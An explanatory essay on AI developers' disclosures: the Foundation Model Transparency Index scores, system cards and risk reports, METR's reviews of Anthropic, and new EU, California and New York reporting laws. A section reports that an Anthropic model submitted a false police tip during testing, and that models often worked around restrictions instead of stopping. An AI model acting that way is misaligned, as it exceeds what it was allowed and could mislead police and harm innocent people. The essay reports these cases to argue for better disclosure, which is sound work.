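The number of appeals cannot show whether explanations help people recognise wrong decisions or only make them more accepting. In an invented example, 100 people lose in court, and 20 of them have received a wrong decision. Without explanations, 60% of people appeal, whether their decision was wrong or correct, which makes 12 justified appeals and 48 unjustified ones. If explanations only make people more accepting, the rate might fall to 45% in both groups, giving 9 justified appeals and 36 unjustified ones. If explanations help people recognise whether the decision was right, there might be 16 justified appeals and 29 unjustified ones. The total is 45 either way, but 11 people do not appeal a wrong decision in the first case and only 4 in the second.

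Researchers could separate the two effects by giving half the participants a ruling with a clear mistake and testing whether explanations make that half more likely to appeal. Courts could look at the share of appeals that succeed. Assuming appeal courts judged every case correctly, that share would stay at 20% in the example if explanations only increased acceptance, but rise to about 36% if they improved understanding.

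## AI developers' disclosures: the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the new reporting laws

A judge can tell the parties that a language model summarised their documents, but not what data its developer trained it on or how it performed in safety tests, which often only the developer knows. A few companies build the large general-purpose models, called foundation models, that thousands of other products depend on. Since 2023, researchers have scored how much these companies disclose, and laws in Europe and the United States now require some disclosures.

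### How a company earns a point

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Each is worth one point, so a company's score is the number of questions it has answered well enough in public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use and effects afterwards.

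The researchers ask each company to submit a report that answers all 100 questions. In 2025 they wrote the reports themselves for six important companies that had not submitted one, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed. Two researchers score every answer separately and then discuss any disagreements (about one in ten answers in 2025). The company can then review its scores and correct or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

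The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that hosts the index, shows how the scoring works. Indicator 3 covers the name of the program that collects web pages for training and how website owners can block it. Anthropic had not submitted a report, so the researchers turned to its system card for Claude 4, a long document on the model's training and testing. According to the card, Anthropic's program obeys robots.txt, a file in which website owners list pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The researchers also found an Anthropic help page with instructions for blocking the program, ClaudeBot. They had found both pieces of information, so Anthropic got the point.

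Indicator 13 covers how the company processes its data before training. The system card mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". The researchers did not award the point, partly because the word "including" makes it unclear whether the list is complete. Their example of a passing answer lists six specific steps in order.

A company can earn a point without following good practice. One indicator covers how a company's data workers are paid and protected, and a company can earn the point by stating that it does not know. Anthropic got no point for its data licensing terms because it called them proprietary, but it could have earned one by stating that its contracts forbade disclosure. The researchers also cannot inspect the companies' internal records, so a point is not proof that a company's answer is true.

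### The results since 2023

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

In the 2025 index, IBM scored far higher than Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last with 14.

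The top three sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask about a model because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on it. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions. But IBM reported spending only about 10 million dollars on its model, so it probably had less to lose by describing it than companies at the frontier do. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged only 30, even though the weights of the models they entered are public.

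Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned an average of 15% of the available points on questions about its size, languages and contents, compared with 25% on how people use their models and 26% on computing power, including energy and water. Only IBM and Writer said how much computing power their final training run took.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to advertise its model. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may only show that the model memorised the answers. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could be used in a lawsuit against the company.

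### How much of the 17-point fall is real

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 41 after the researchers changed most of the questions. The results page sums up the fall as "Companies score worse this year", but only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the rest were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. Some became stricter. A company could once get a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as general as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

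The set of companies changed too. The four that entered in 2025 averaged 21.5 points, while the five that dropped out had averaged about 63 the year before. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points, compared with 17 for the overall average.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the others, partly because they can add facts they have not published elsewhere. Mistral, whose score fell 37 points, wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

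Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. The decline therefore looks real for several companies, but the 17-point figure exaggerates it. The 21-point rise in 2024 also needs caution, because that was the first year companies wrote their own reports, and much of the improvement came from facts they published in them.

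No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues expect it to show more openness about training data because of a new European requirement. Comparisons with the 2025 edition will be much more reliable if they keep the same questions.

### From model cards to risk reports

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers attach a short document to every model. It would describe the model's intended uses, how the developer tested it, and how well it worked for different groups of people. A company considering a face-analysis model, for example, could see whether it made more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with other groups. Model cards became common, but *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 32,000 cards that found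 the information often missing or uneven.

The leading developers now publish system cards, which describe a model and the safeguards around it and can run to well over a hundred pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues, with evidence, that the danger from its models is low. These reports can cover models that the company uses only internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this matters because developers increasingly use very capable models to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. A system card published with a public release does not cover the months of internal use before it.

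Developers write these documents about their own products, and outside checks are still rare. The non-profit METR has done several for Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence that emerged later supported it. Without the review, readers might have accepted the conclusion on inadequate evidence, and might have trusted the same kind of survey again when the risk was higher.

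The terms of such reviews vary a lot. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, tested the model over ten working days, and let Anthropic edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But under such terms, the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

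Evaluators' funding is another concern. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment in autumn 2026, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce, another evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder control over its findings, but readers of its reports on Anthropic would still want to know about the donations from Anthropic employees.

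### What the laws require

California's legislature explained its law, SB 53, by stating that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a collection of safety rules and examples). The EU and New York have also passed laws on developers' disclosures.

| | For the public | For authorities |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request; for the most powerful models, serious incidents and, under the code of practice, risk reports |
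| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Serious incidents, with a shorter deadline |

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers must give technical information to companies that build products on their models. They have extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

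A code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. By late 2025 seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed all of it and xAI had signed part, while Meta had refused. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each model in the "systemic risk" class, but publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing the technical documents. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the code's authors. Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers. The main exception is the summary of training data, the subject on which companies score worst.

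California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model they must also publish a summary of those assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

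SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The rule is sensible because an investigator can later check whether a redaction was justified.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. It closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a new office to oversee them.

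All three laws send much of the most sensitive information only to officials. This can work well if the officials have the skills to find mistakes and the power to demand more information. But the public needs some sign that officials are using those skills and powers, and an anonymised annual summary will not show whether anyone questioned a particular company's risk report.

### The White House accord on outside auditors

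The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI). They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

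A company can also hire an auditor without publishing the audit. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules, and shareholders can read their opinion. The accord would be stronger if the companies committed to publishing the auditors' conclusions, including unfavourable ones, and a list of what the auditors could not see.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. The first major result came on 5 November, from METR's attempt to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems make the development of their successors much faster, governments and the public have less time to react to new dangers.

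Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

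Part of the evidence is public. An index that combines results from many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models were included. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for such tests than other companies' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

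METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because other experts might well interpret the evidence differently but cannot see it. If a single document had settled the matter, readers could reasonably have relied on METR to confirm that it existed.

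METR's access still revealed something that the public could not have found out alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

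The published wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research in the company's safety policy. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

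The assessment partly succeeded as a test of openness. An outsider compared the public account with the private one and could report that they differed. But readers have to rely mostly on METR's judgement about whether "about twice" is right. Nobody independent of both organisations has publicly checked whether each redaction was necessary. Anthropic could let a third party with no stake in the result do this, much as European courts can inspect a credit agency's trade secrets before deciding what to disclose.

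### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

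According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did no harm. But a more convincing tip could have led detectives to waste time or question an innocent person. An early warning would have taken Anthropic almost no effort. The reasons Anthropic gives for other redactions do not apply to this one, because competitors could learn little from the text of a false tip.

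The new laws would probably not have helped. Under SB 53, a serious incident generally involves death, injury or a sharply increased risk of catastrophe, so a tip in a spam folder would not qualify. California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which limits its value for incidents the developer has not noticed. The delay in Philadelphia included the time before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring might have shortened it more than a stricter deadline.

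An additional rule would cover such cases. A developer that discovers its model has contacted an outside organisation by mistake should promptly tell that organisation, even if the harm seems trivial. The organisation can usually judge the harm better than the developer can. For example, Anthropic can only guess whether a tip entered a case file, which police officers can check.

### Reasons for withholding information

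Anthropic told the index team that it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators because the information was proprietary and disclosing it would harm the company's competitive position. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that details of its training data could help someone plant harmful material in it, and that figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could reveal its methods to competitors or help attackers reverse-engineer the model.

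Google's argument is reasonable for a detailed recipe but less convincing for a single figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on companies to start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model. They already know the figure, so they could publish it at once. It would help researchers judge how much of AI's progress comes from more computing power. The EU and California also use the figure to decide which models their stricter duties cover. If companies keep it secret, outsiders can only estimate whether a model is over the threshold.

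Companies can also describe some of their security measures without weakening them, just as a bank can say that it has a vault and guards without publishing the combination. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed to the index how they protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail reduces security little, if at all.

The misuse argument is strongest where information leads directly to harm. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, points out that if developers document their safeguards, offenders can find the models that have none. Careful customers can use the same documents to avoid those models. The paper adds that disclosure works only if developers must install the safeguards before release. In this case, a regulator should see the details and block unsafe models, and the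 public should learn only whether a model passed.

### O'Neill on trust and information

Long before these laws, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more openness does not automatically produce more trust, and that people should want to trust only those who deserve it. To do that, they need information they can check and assess. Large amounts of material they cannot sort or test may leave them more confused or lead them to trust the wrong people.

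Much of what developers publish is hard for ordinary users to judge. Few could tell whether a survey described in a risk report had too small a sample, and even fewer would probably read that far. The people who design these documents seem to write for readers like themselves. When Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people, only 28% of ordinary users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers.

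O'Neill's argument also shows a limit of the index, which gives a company a point for a sufficiently precise answer whether or not anyone can test or use it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, propose asking first who will read a disclosure and which decision it should inform. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, take a similar approach for German public authorities that need to choose a language model. They compare 39 models on tasks such as summarising documents, and also rate each provider's transparency. An official comparing two suppliers can use this rating to choose the more open one.

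Most people cannot assess the details, but that is no reason to publish less, because specialists can do it for them. Civio did this with BOSCO, and METR's objections to the February survey show that specialists find real faults. The public then has to decide whether to trust the specialists, but the evidence for that is much easier to understand: who paid them, what they could see, whether the company could edit or block their report, and what it removed. METR and Transluce already publish much of this. Developers could add a list of every outside review they have commissioned, including any they blocked, so that readers can see whether only the favourable ones are published.
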